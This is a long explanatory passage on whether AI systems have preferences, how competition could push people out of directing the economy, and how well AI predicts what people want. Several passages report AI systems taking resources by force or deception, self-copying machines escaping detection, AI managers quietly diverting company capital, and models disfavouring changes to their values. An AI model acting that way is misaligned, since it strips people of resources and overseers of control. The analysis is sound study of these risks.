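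Most of all, the models chose questions that the researchers had written by working backwards from what models produce when free to write anything. That output is mostly contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and silence. Wang and colleagues call some of these preferences "private" because neither the training objectives nor the developers' commercial interests obviously explain them. But models may choose the contemplative questions simply because those prompts lead to the text they are most likely to produce. The study included no models from before the final stages of training, so it could not show where the preferences came from.

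More capable models made fewer circular choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circularity. For occupational tasks, the trend was weak and statistically insignificant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured options in a particular position.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, such as from a slight recovery from an illness to a complete one. Models compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same statement. On average, the 16 model configurations passed in only 59.5% of cases, and the best passed in 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they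 picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

The test is strict, because a model fails if it picks the fourth rung in ten of 20 trials and the fifth in nine. Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models did better. With reasoning switched on, a smaller version of GPT-5.4 passed 74.3% of the time and the standard version 58.6%. Reasoning before answering helped every version of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's score. A model can therefore misrank options that differ only slightly, even if its preferences are rarely circular.

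The preferences a model shows also depend on context. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Several families of models often reversed their choice when the two options swapped positions, especially for delays of one to five years, which is about how far ahead a café has to look when deciding whether to buy an espresso machine. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the deployment setting also reshapes a model's apparent values.

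Language models probably do have some preferences, in the limited sense of a lasting tendency to choose one thing over another. These tendencies are patchy, as people's are, but they could still affect an economy. Suppose 10,000 firms each let an AI agent choose between a laboratory project and an equally profitable property project. If the agents' preferences were independent, the firms would split about evenly. If all the agents shared a preference that made them pick the laboratory 70% of the time, about 7,000 firms would choose it, although no owner had asked for that. Wang and colleagues found similar preferences across models, though the similarity was weaker for occupations than for questions.

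A tilt of this kind is far from an economy that serves AI systems' own purposes. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. Today's models seem to have preferences that show in their choices, but there is less evidence that they will work to satisfy those preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences were less favorable to future changes to their values, but did not find models resisting such changes.

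People don't control these preferences just because models learn from human writing and people train them. Parents also shape a child's tastes without deciding what the adult will buy. A better objection is that people have no reason to satisfy a machine's preferences unless the machine has interests that count morally. If an AI system took over the region's groundwater to cool computers that wrote essays about silence, it would show that an economy can run on a machine's ends, but the farmers would still have no reason to accept those ends.

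### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, whoever holds them. A preference records that somebody ranks one option above another, but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. Without the reasons, a system can't tell how a preference should carry over to a new case. Somebody who always buys the cheapest eggs may be short of money or may not know how the hens live, and which reason is true affects what they would buy after a pay rise.

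Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons. People who have never had a chance to go to school may stop wanting to, so a system that served their present wants would help to keep them uneducated. A system that instead served the wants they would have after schooling would need a reason to favour those wants, and the reason could not come from the preferences themselves, because the question is which preferences to serve.

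The alternative is to have each AI system follow norms that suit its role. A good assistant, on this account, admits uncertainty about what a person wants, respects their values as well as their immediate requests, and may refuse to harm others. It treats preferences as evidence about how to do its job well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much current training already works like this, since the people who compare a model's answers usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful the answers are, rather than which ones they enjoy. For systems that affect many people, everyone with a stake should negotiate the norms.

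This changes the form of human input without removing it. A company's water-management system might follow a rule that households come before industry, and that farmers get a hearing before it cuts their supply. Users would still tell the system how much water they wanted, but the most important human decisions would be made earlier, by the people who negotiated the rule, and they would have more influence than the users. Farmers who disliked the rule would have to get it changed, because they couldn't go elsewhere as a shopper who dislikes a café can.

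Agreement on norms can also protect people whom a count of preferences would ignore. If most users would enjoy a model that writes stories copied from copyrighted books, adding up their enjoyment might favour allowing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, on the principle that mutual respect means taking their claims seriously. Norms reduce disagreement about ends but don't remove it. People who disagree about religion may still agree on much of what a good pharmacist does, but they may not agree on whether the pharmacist should supply abortion pills.

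An AI system could draft the norms and even predict which ones people would accept. But adopting those norms without asking them would be like cancelling the reservoir referendum because the result was predictable.

The norms of a good assistant also limit how much it should decide for people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to inform a person who faces a hard choice, such as whether to emigrate, and to remain neutral about which option is best. An AI system that followed this norm would let people choose many ends for themselves, even if it could choose those ends well. It would also have to wait for their answers, while a competitor's system went ahead without asking.

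## The case that competition would push humans out of the directing role

A firm whose software waits for people to answer is slower than a rival whose software goes ahead without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, because of disadvantages like this, people would lose their influence over the economy if managers, investors and shoppers simply kept choosing whatever worked better or cost less.

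Kulveit and colleagues think economies serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by boycotting a company. Economies also depend on human work, so an economy that stops meeting people's basic needs eventually breaks down. They consider this dependence more important than deliberate steering, but easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

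### How people would lose influence

The argument starts with payments for labour, which make up about 60% of US GDP. These payments fund most consumer spending, which is about 70% of GDP. If AI does people's work more cheaply, that money goes to whoever owns the AI, households have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what households want.

Wages might rise for a long time first. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a collection of tasks, with machines taking over ever more complex ones. Wages then depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If enough very complex tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a different case, in which machines take over every task within a fixed time. Wages grow at first but collapse before the last task is automated, so rising wages would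 not prove that workers were safe.

Employers may automate even when this hurts them as a group. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, summarise a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which competition leads firms to automate too much, because lost jobs also mean lost customers. Suppose ten firms each employ one worker for $40,000, and each worker spends the whole wage evenly across the ten firms. Software could do each job for $10,000, paid to a supplier that buys nothing from the firms. If lost sales are all lost profit, a firm that automates saves $30,000 and loses $4,000 in sales from its own worker, so it gains $26,000. If all ten automate, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000 in sales, which leaves it $10,000 worse off, although automating was the better choice for each firm whatever the others did.

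Firms would delegate decisions as well as tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to choose investments and suppliers faster and better than people, so a firm that insisted on strict human oversight would fall behind. A human expert takes years to train, but a firm can copy a trained model for the cost of the computing power. Firms that employ people must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. And if people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them will spend years learning it, making AI harder to do without.

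Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which decision-makers act in sequence, and each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The one with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. Suppose a human manager corrects 60% of errors and spoils 5% of sound decisions, a ratio of 12. An AI that corrects 80% and spoils 10% has a ratio of 8, so the human should decide last. If a better AI still corrects 80% but spoils only 4%, its ratio is 20, and the AI should decide last. Hadfield and Koh also cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than AI combined with people.

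The rule assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an error, and people agree on this more easily for a factual claim than for a decision to close a hospital ward. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on decisions whose results a firm can measure. But it can also change a firm's goals, because a firm that considers anything besides profit may lose out to one that considers only profit.

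The last step in the argument is that spending by or for AI grows. As AI systems control more resources, sellers adapt to them, until most economic activity might consist of building computers for calculations that no person understands or needs. This step has the least support. It requires AI systems to acquire their own money, or people with money to let AI systems spend it on things those people do not want.

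### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 10,000 while people's spending doubles from 70 to 140. If prices and population stay the same, people can buy twice as much as before, but the share of output their purchases direct falls from 70% to 1.4%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

Whether people have stopped directing the economy depends on what the other 9,860 is for. Even at the start, 30 of the 100 went to things other than household purchases, such as factories and government services. If firms are building power stations so that people can buy more later, part of the 9,860 is derived demand, and people's influence is much greater than 1.4%. The 1.4% figure is accurate if nobody will ever consume what the investment produces, or if AI systems decide what the investment is for.

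In the absolute form of disempowerment, people compete with AI for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a hectare grows food worth $1,000 a year and a data-centre company offers $5,000 in rent. The landowner is better off accepting. But if enough landowners do the same, food becomes scarce, and people without land may be unable to afford it. Kulveit and colleagues add that other things could still be abundant, including entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters.

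### Companies without human customers

Scott Alexander's 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?* describes how an ordinary company could lose its connection to people. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys the car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Alexander calls an economy of such companies "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

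He also describes the smallest version of such an economy, in which one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. If a robot contains one tonne of steel and digs up enough ore for two tonnes before it wears out, the number of robots doubles with each generation, even though nobody outside the two companies wants robots or steel. But like any closed group of businesses, the two would need outside customers if they had to pay for ore or electricity.

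Alexander considers an objection to his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every company in the chain should serve human demand, at least indirectly. People would also be the "stockholders of last resort", since a person must have made the first investment. He isn't sure this is right. A company's present customers determine what it makes now, whatever the reason it was founded. Alexander worries that if each of a hundred layers of companies departs slightly from what the one before it wanted, the last may have little to do with anyone's wants. He mentions people who considered building floating platforms between New York and London to trade shares slightly faster, and wonders whose need this would serve.

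He also imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. If the charity started with 0.1% of the money, 99.9% of the preferences guiding the economy would still be human at first, but the charity's share could grow.

### Machines that absorb resources

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes humans and machines in the same terms. Standard economics treats what people buy for themselves as consumption and what goes into machines as investment. Korinek calls both absorption, meaning the use of resources to maintain, improve or multiply an entity. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes his example that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". In each period, everything the economy produces goes to one or the other:

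*Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)*

Here *Xʰ* and *Xᵐ* are what humans and machines absorb, and *Y* is total output. Output depends on human labour *Lʰ* and machine labour *Lᵐ*, each multiplied by its productivity *A*, and on a fixed resource *T*, such as land. If human labour adds little, output can continue without humans. Machines would need enough resources to replace themselves, but they wouldn't need to be conscious.

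Korinek then asks how many humans and machines an economy could sustain indefinitely. Supporting more unproductive machines leaves less for people, but if machines are productive enough, more of them can support more people. The model shows that a machine-only economy is possible but doesn't predict one. The outcome depends on who commands the resources. Machines could gain command of them within a system of property rights if they started with some wealth and were then more productive or more patient than people. They could also take resources outside that system by outwitting people or using force, much as a computer virus already absorbs computing power it doesn't own.

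Alexander's charity shows how a patient investor could come to own much of an economy. Suppose the charity owns 0.1% of the economy's capital, all capital earns 5% a year, and the charity reinvests everything while everybody else spends what they earn. If the return stayed at 5%, the charity would own half the capital after about 142 years without cheating or coercing anyone. In practice, the return would probably fall as capital accumulated, and people could save too. The danger is greatest where an AI system saves far more than people do and nobody can make it pay out its earnings.

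Korinek thinks the scarcity of resources such as land is what endangers people. Thomas Malthus argued that a population grows until each person has barely enough to live on. In Korinek's version, machines multiply instead, and they bid up the price of land and energy until people who own neither fall below subsistence. He lists three possible policies: providing regular subsistence incomes, reserving property rights for humans, and steering technological progress.

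### Machines that copy themselves too readily

In Korinek's account, machines need wealth or force to displace people. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy where machines displace people with neither, even though people own the firms and the electricity and can unplug any machine.

A machine in this model is a piece of hardware run by an AI program. Hardware lasts for one round, so machines must build their own replacements. Each program has a number *h*. It uses its first *h* units of output to build new machines, copies itself onto them, and makes consumer goods with the rest. Suppose a machine gets enough electricity to produce three units. With *h* = 1, it replaces itself and makes two units of goods, while with *h* = 1.1, it leaves 1.1 machines and makes 1.9 units of goods.

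Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with *h* above 1. If buyers can read every program, the market can contain these machines, because nobody will pay for ones that copy themselves too much. A firm that has one earns nothing from the extra copies, so it gives the machine less electricity. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest, and their number grows by 10% a round.

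Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies between these two. Buyers see how many new machines a machine has built, plus or minus a random error of at most *a*. A sound machine builds exactly one, so any reading above 1 + *a* exposes a faulty machine. Even if buyers then destroy all of an exposed machine's copies, the faulty machines multiply each round by:

*h × probability that the reading is no higher than 1 + a*

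Suppose the error is never larger than 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit:

| Copies per machine | Chance of exposure | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |

The machine that builds 1.05 copies dies out, but the one that builds 1.01 spreads, because as the fault gets smaller, the chance of exposure falls faster than the advantage in copying. More accurate readings would stop the 1.01 machine, but not one with a smaller fault. Ely and Szentes prove that, however accurate the readings, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing. People still own all the electricity, but its price is zero because no machine will turn it into anything they want.

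The proof compares stable and unstable states of the economy but doesn't cover how long the economy takes to move from one to the other. In the example, the number of faulty machines doubles in about 140 rounds. With readings ten times as accurate, machines that build 1.0001 copies each would still spread, but their number would take about 14,000 rounds to double. Firms might notice falling output of consumer goods long before that.

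The result also depends on how errors in the readings are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the likelihood of an error falls smoothly to zero as its size approaches the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would expose the 1.01 machine 5% of the time, and it would die out as long as buyers destroyed its copies.

More importantly, firms in the model can't rewrite a program or reinstall the original, because new machines come only from existing ones. A real developer can keep a copy of the original program, but that helps only if the copy is sound and somebody has a reason to switch back. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post on an earlier draft, suggests two other changes to the model. Ely and Szentes assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, but rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing.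 People could also have more options in their contracts with machines than choosing whether to destroy faulty ones.

### Evolution or breeding

Other researchers dispute the broader idea that evolution would make AI systems serve themselves. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes the debate that followed Dan Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In reply, *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to domestication, because developers and customers have foresight and choose which systems to copy. Even in a ruthless market, they could select for traits such as docility and obedience. The paper accepts that AI systems could be very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision. Boudry repeats in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

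This is a good reply to anyone who thinks selection always favours selfishness. It is less effective against Ely and Szentes, because the firms in their model also choose which machines to run and would reject the faulty ones if they could identify them. A breeder can select for tameness because a dog that bites is easy to notice. Firms could likewise select against harmful traits in AI systems if those traits showed up before the systems became widespread.

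### Owners and taxpayers

If people own the machines, they don't need wages. *Superintelligence 17*, notes on a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a future in which AI is a cheap substitute for human workers and the law protects property well. Capital would earn all the income, and its owners would become very rich. Krier's claim that people would remain the beneficiaries of automation is plausible under these conditions. In an economy where wages are 60 and profits are 40, full automation would turn all 100 into profits. If everybody held equal shares, their total income would still be 100, but if some people held none, they would lose all their income.

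Governments could also ban AI systems from holding property, which is Korinek's second policy. This would prevent Alexander's charity from growing, if courts could enforce the ban against it. Alexander describes a ride-hailing service that runs itself, takes payment in cryptocurrency, and offers a bounty to anyone who lends it processing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the service would keep running. In the Ely and Szentes model, the ban would have no effect, because the machines already own nothing.

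Redistribution is the most direct way to sustain people's demand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that even if machines came to dominate human labour, governments could, under plausible conditions, compensate the losers with taxes that don't distort the economy. The usual example is a land tax, because nobody can respond by making less land. Alexander suggests giving every citizen a few shares. Either plan would require a major change since, as *The economics of transformative AI* points out, present tax systems rely on people earning wages.

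Keeping people comfortable would take much less redistribution than keeping them in charge. In the economy that grew to 10,000, transferring 10% of output would add 1,000 to people's spending of 140. They could then spend about eight times as much as before, but their purchases would direct only 11.4% of output. Restoring their original 70% share would mean transferring nearly 69% of output every year.

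Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep making such transfers. States have relied on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, and the companies could use their profits to influence policy. The objection is plausible, but it only describes incentives, and voters could still elect a government that raised the transfers. Redistribution would be easier to secure while the state still needed people's work.

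### When people keep buying from one another

Two trading models from 2026 suggest that people might choose not to buy from superior AI. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents who pass a fixed amount of money around and care about their average satisfaction over the very long run. Each agent can either buy from others or keep its money and make things for itself.

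Suppose a baker and a tailor have one dollar between them. The baker gets 10 units of satisfaction a round by keeping the dollar and making her own clothes, and 15 in a round when she spends it on the tailor's clothes. The tailor always spends it with her in the next round, so if she buys from him, she has the dollar only half the time and averages 7.5 units a round, less than the 10 she gets by making her own. Buying is worthwhile only if the tailor's clothes are worth at least 20 units to her. In general, two agents will trade only if each at least doubles the satisfaction they get from a dollar.

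In a model with two humans and two more capable AI systems, two separate economies form. The AI systems offer every buyer more for a dollar than a human can, so the AI systems never buy from humans. Money that humans pay to AI systems therefore never returns to humans, and in every equilibrium humans buy only from humans, however good the AI systems' products are.

Yang and colleagues give a version with two humans, one AI system and a single unit of wealth. The first human gets 100 units of satisfaction by buying from the AI system and only 5 by buying from the second human. But the second human spends the money with the first, so it comes back every other round. If *γ* is how much the first human values the next round relative to this one, buying from the other human is better when:

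*5 / (1 − γ²) > 100*

This requires *γ* to be above about 0.975, so the first human must value the next round almost as much as the present one. The second human gets 100 units by buying from the first and 80 by buying from the AI system, so they have no reason to switch.

These results depend heavily on the small number of people. If a million people spread their spending evenly, and each had the first human's choices and a *γ* of 0.99, a dollar paid to a neighbour would come back to any one person so rarely that the prospect would be worth only about 0.0005 units. Each of them would take the 100 units from the AI system, and the money would drain out of the human economy. To prevent this, people would need a collective rule, such as a tax on purchases from AI.

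The models also leave out human ownership. If people owned the AI systems, the money they spent on the systems' products would return to them as dividends, so they would have no reason to avoid those better products. Even if people traded only with each other, they would direct only their own part of the economy. The AI systems' part would still need land and energy, so the competition that Korinek describes could continue without trade between the two parts.

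### Companies run by AI

Whether money paid to an AI-run business comes back to people depends on who may own the business. Hadfield and Koh describe two legal approaches. The first is to register every AI agent to a person or organisation that is liable for what the agent does, but courts are usually reluctant to hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or control. The second is to make AI agents legal persons that others can sue, like corporations. The agents would then need assets in their own names for a court to seize.

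Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, combine parts of both to propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. AI systems would run it, but by law identifiable humans would have to own it. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and no action in the company's name would be valid without it. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. Businesses would have to check these credentials before dealing with an AI agent, which could make it harder for something like Alexander's ride-hailing service to find partners.

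Arbel and colleagues want AI systems to have the use of property so that they have something to lose. A court can fine an A-corp, so an AI manager that needs the money for its goals has a reason to obey the law. They also argue that AI systems would be less likely to seek power by hidden means if they had a legal way to build up assets. They expect managers to share control only with AI systems that have the same goals, because others might waste or steal the company's resources. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money, leaving those that pursue coherent goals.

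Those goals need not be the owner's. Suppose two A-corps each start with $100 million and earn 10% a year. One pays all its earnings to its owner. The other pays out 2% of its capital each year and reinvests the rest of its earnings, so it has about $1 billion after 30 years, while the first still has $100 million. The second owner may be pleased, since the shares are worth ten times as much. But if the manager always finds a reason to delay larger payments, the capital is used for the manager's projects for as long as the owner accepts this.

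Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an A-corp's owner and manager may want different things. An owner who objected could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. An owner whose A-corp did well might instead pay its AI systems "salaries" by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. Owners would then be funding goals that no human had chosen, though they would have agreed to this and could stop the payments.

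Arbel and colleagues also answer the charge that A-corps would speed up disempowerment. They point out that without A-corps, the returns from automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds. Such taxes might discourage work less than taxes on people do, because AI systems may have no use for leisure. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only after it had proved trustworthy.

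Requiring human ownership makes these measures easier to apply, because the state can identify each A-corp's owner. It doesn't stop one person from owning thousands of A-corps while most people own none. It also leaves owners under the same competitive pressure as before, since an owner who insisted on approving every large decision might earn less than one who left everything to the manager.

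## How well AI systems can tell what people want

A firm whose AI manager acts without consulting anyone gains from the extra speed only if the manager correctly predicts what customers want. If AI systems could predict people's preferences as well as people can report them, firms and governments would learn little by asking. People's claim to direct the economy would then rest on what they own and on their right to be consulted. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI systems can judge quite well what people like on average but are much worse at telling how one person differs from another.

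### Designing games for strangers

Some economists expect people to keep a role in production because they have better taste, meaning a better sense of what other people will enjoy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested this in a small market for computer games. They ran three preregistered studies with 1,025 people in the United States, recording their plans before collecting the data.

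In the first study, 296 participants each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, playing the latest version between rounds. For comparison, a language model received one general request to make the same basic game more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote a paragraph of ideas for the same coding agent but could not play or improve the result.

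The participants then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a new game instead of the basic one for at least a minute. A computer drew a random price, and they bought the game if the price was below their stated maximum. As in a second-price auction, participants did best by stating their true maximum.

On average, customers would pay 47 cents for a game the AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one a person had designed. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and had 549 new customers value the results. The professionals' games got better ratings than the amateurs' but still earned less than the AI's. Customers found the AI's games more creative as well as more fun and polished. No group of outstanding human designers beat the AI's best work.

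The designers hadn't expected this. Amateurs predicted that their own games would earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

The market was very small, with games that took minutes to make and about a minute to play. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure how far the result extends to music or books, where a few hits earn most of the money. The experiment also tested only general taste, since neither the people nor the AI knew anything about the particular customer. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people will keep design jobs because they understand other people better than AI does. The researchers still found out which games were better by asking customers to pay for them, so the experiment doesn't show that customers have become unnecessary.

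### Paying for a human hand

People might also keep a role in production because buyers value human work for its own sake. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers, but not others, who had designed each game. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents among customers who weren't told and 6.0 cents among those who were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Customers who weren't told put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human designs. Telling customers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. But an AI agent had written the code for every game, so even the human designs were not entirely human work.

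By contrast, *What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) describes an experiment in which people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one. Imas, an economist, expects people to spend more on teachers, therapists, tailors and other human services as automation makes ordinary goods cheap. He cites Starbucks, which tried running its cafés with fewer workers, then went back to hiring more baristas. Philip Trammell, who disagrees, replied in the comments that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. He thinks this is mostly because inventors keep giving them other things to buy.

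Even if Imas is right about who will have work, people can keep their jobs without having any say in how their industry is run. An AI-run hotel chain could hire thousands of human receptionists because guests like them, while software decided where to build hotels and what to charge. Imas acknowledges that a tailor whose customers value the human touch may still be "selling relational labor to capital".

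The hotel's guests have some influence because they are buyers, and they would have just as much if they preferred robots. A preference for human receptionists is only one of the tastes hotels might respond to. To find out whether guests direct the hotel business, one would have to see whether hotels change when guests' tastes change, whether toward human staff or toward robots.

### Surveys without respondents

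Before launching a product, companies usually ask a panel of consumers whether they would buy it. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could answer instead, using 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. Some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and the rest for the consultancy PyMC Labs, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

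The researchers gave a model a respondent's age, income and other details, showed it the product idea, and asked how likely that person was to buy the product. When the model had to pick a number from 1 to 5, it nearly always chose 3. So the researchers let it answer in words, and software turned each answer into a rating by comparing it with five reference statements.

Two human panels don't agree perfectly on which products are most appealing, so the researchers first measured how closely they agree. They repeatedly split each real panel into random halves and correlated the two halves' average ratings across the 57 products. The artificial panel achieved 90% of that correlation, compared with 65% for a conventional machine-learning model trained on half of the surveys.

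Realistic answers can be misleading. In another test, the researchers left out the personal details. The model's answers were spread across the scale much as people's were, but its score fell to about 50%. Without those details, it rated almost everything highly, as real customers do, but picked up little about which products they liked more.

This is a strong result for a company deciding which of several ideas to develop. It concerns how likely panel members say they are, on average, to buy a familiar kind of product. To predict which products each customer would like, a company would need a model of each customer.

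### Copies of particular people

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that has enough information about one person to answer questions as that person would. In an encouraging early study, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a twin from each interview. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached about 70%.

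*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, made up of 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a job. Each digital twin, an AI simulation of a particular person, had that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, measured as a share of the scale, so an accuracy of 1 means no gap. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

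| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 personal answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Peng and colleagues tested a model that predicted people's answers with 75% accuracy, compared with 63% for random answers. Giving the model hundreds of a person's other answers barely improved its accuracy over giving it demographic facts alone. It did raise the correlation between predicted and actual answers, but only to a level that Peng and colleagues compare to the link between height and intelligence. Other models and settings helped little, and the best correlation was 0.232.

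Peng and colleagues use an example to show how correlation can improve while accuracy does not. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins that know only their background might both answer 3. Better-informed twins might answer 3 and 5, which gets the order right but is still one point off for each person. Knowing the order would help a firm choose which of the two to approach, but not help an agent decide how much to spend on either person's behalf.

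The two studies also reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Most people would rather live beside a clean river than a dirty one, so a twin can match many of a person's answers by giving the popular answer every time. Measuring correlation across people removes this advantage. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where models with low average error often gave answers close to what they would have predicted for anybody.

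The twins' mistakes also had a pattern. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and more factual knowledge than the answers of their human counterparts. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. A city that consulted twins instead of residents would therefore underestimate how much its residents disagree and overestimate their enthusiasm for technology.

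An AI twin can also sound like someone without sharing that person's preferences. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the system and the researcher, and correctly identified the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When they had to choose between the system and a friend imitating the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, either result could be due to chance. The conversations were about problems like getting a baby elephant down from a skyscraper, so even if the system had fooled everyone, that would have shown little about whether it could predict what the researcher would buy or vote for.

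### How many people one could stop asking

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, ask how many fewer people a researcher could survey by using twins as well, without losing precision. Suppose the aim is to estimate an average, and twins are available for as many extra people as needed. Human answers correct the twins' overall bias, and the saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between people's answers and their twins':

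*largest share of people one need not ask = ρ²*

A correlation of 0.2 would reduce the number of people a survey needs by only 4%, from 1,000 to 960. Halving the number would require a correlation of about 0.71, and reducing it to one person in ten would require about 0.95.

The researchers applied this reasoning to 12 experiments on twins built from the same 500 questions. The median correlation was 0.028, which would reduce the number of respondents needed by less than 0.1%. The highest was 0.26, which would reduce it by about 7%. In an experiment on how framing a choice affects people's answers, the twins showed a slightly larger average effect than people did, but the correlation was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about which people the framing affected.

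Those twins ran on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about how political opponents see each other, where knowing someone's party should help. Some measures improved, but the improvements didn't reliably reduce the number of people they needed to ask.

A firm that needs only a rough answer can skip the survey more often. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins estimated the average answer about as well as a survey of ten people would. That may be accurate enough for choosing a bottle's colour, but few towns would rely on a survey of ten residents to decide whether to build a reservoir.

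### Two meetings against an unlimited search

Imperfect copies of people could still be useful if they can search far more options than a person can. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models this trade-off using the search for a partner, and also applies the model to hiring and buying a home. Each person has attributes, such as sense of humour or attitude to punctuality, and the searcher wants somebody as similar as possible. An AI clone has the same attributes as its person, plus a random error in each. The searcher can either meet a few people and choose the best match, or let a platform compare clones and accept the person whose clone is closest.

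The platform does well when matching depends on one attribute. Suppose people are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the searcher is at 0. The closest of *m* people met in person is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away, or about 0.33 after two meetings. If each clone's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the searcher would need 17 meetings to do better than a platform with unlimited candidates. More candidates can't remove the remaining distance, because two clones may match perfectly when the people they represent don't.

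Liang proves that as the number of attributes grows, the number of meetings needed falls to two. This happens because people become more distinctive, so close matches are rare, and the clones that look closest are increasingly those whose errors happen to cancel out real differences. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates, two meetings were better once there were about 150 attributes.

Her formulas also show how small the victory is:

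| Attributes | Average distance to one random person | Average distance to the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.866 |
| 150 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

With 150 attributes, meeting a second person barely helps, but meeting two people still beats using the platform because the platform's choice is hardly better than a random stranger.

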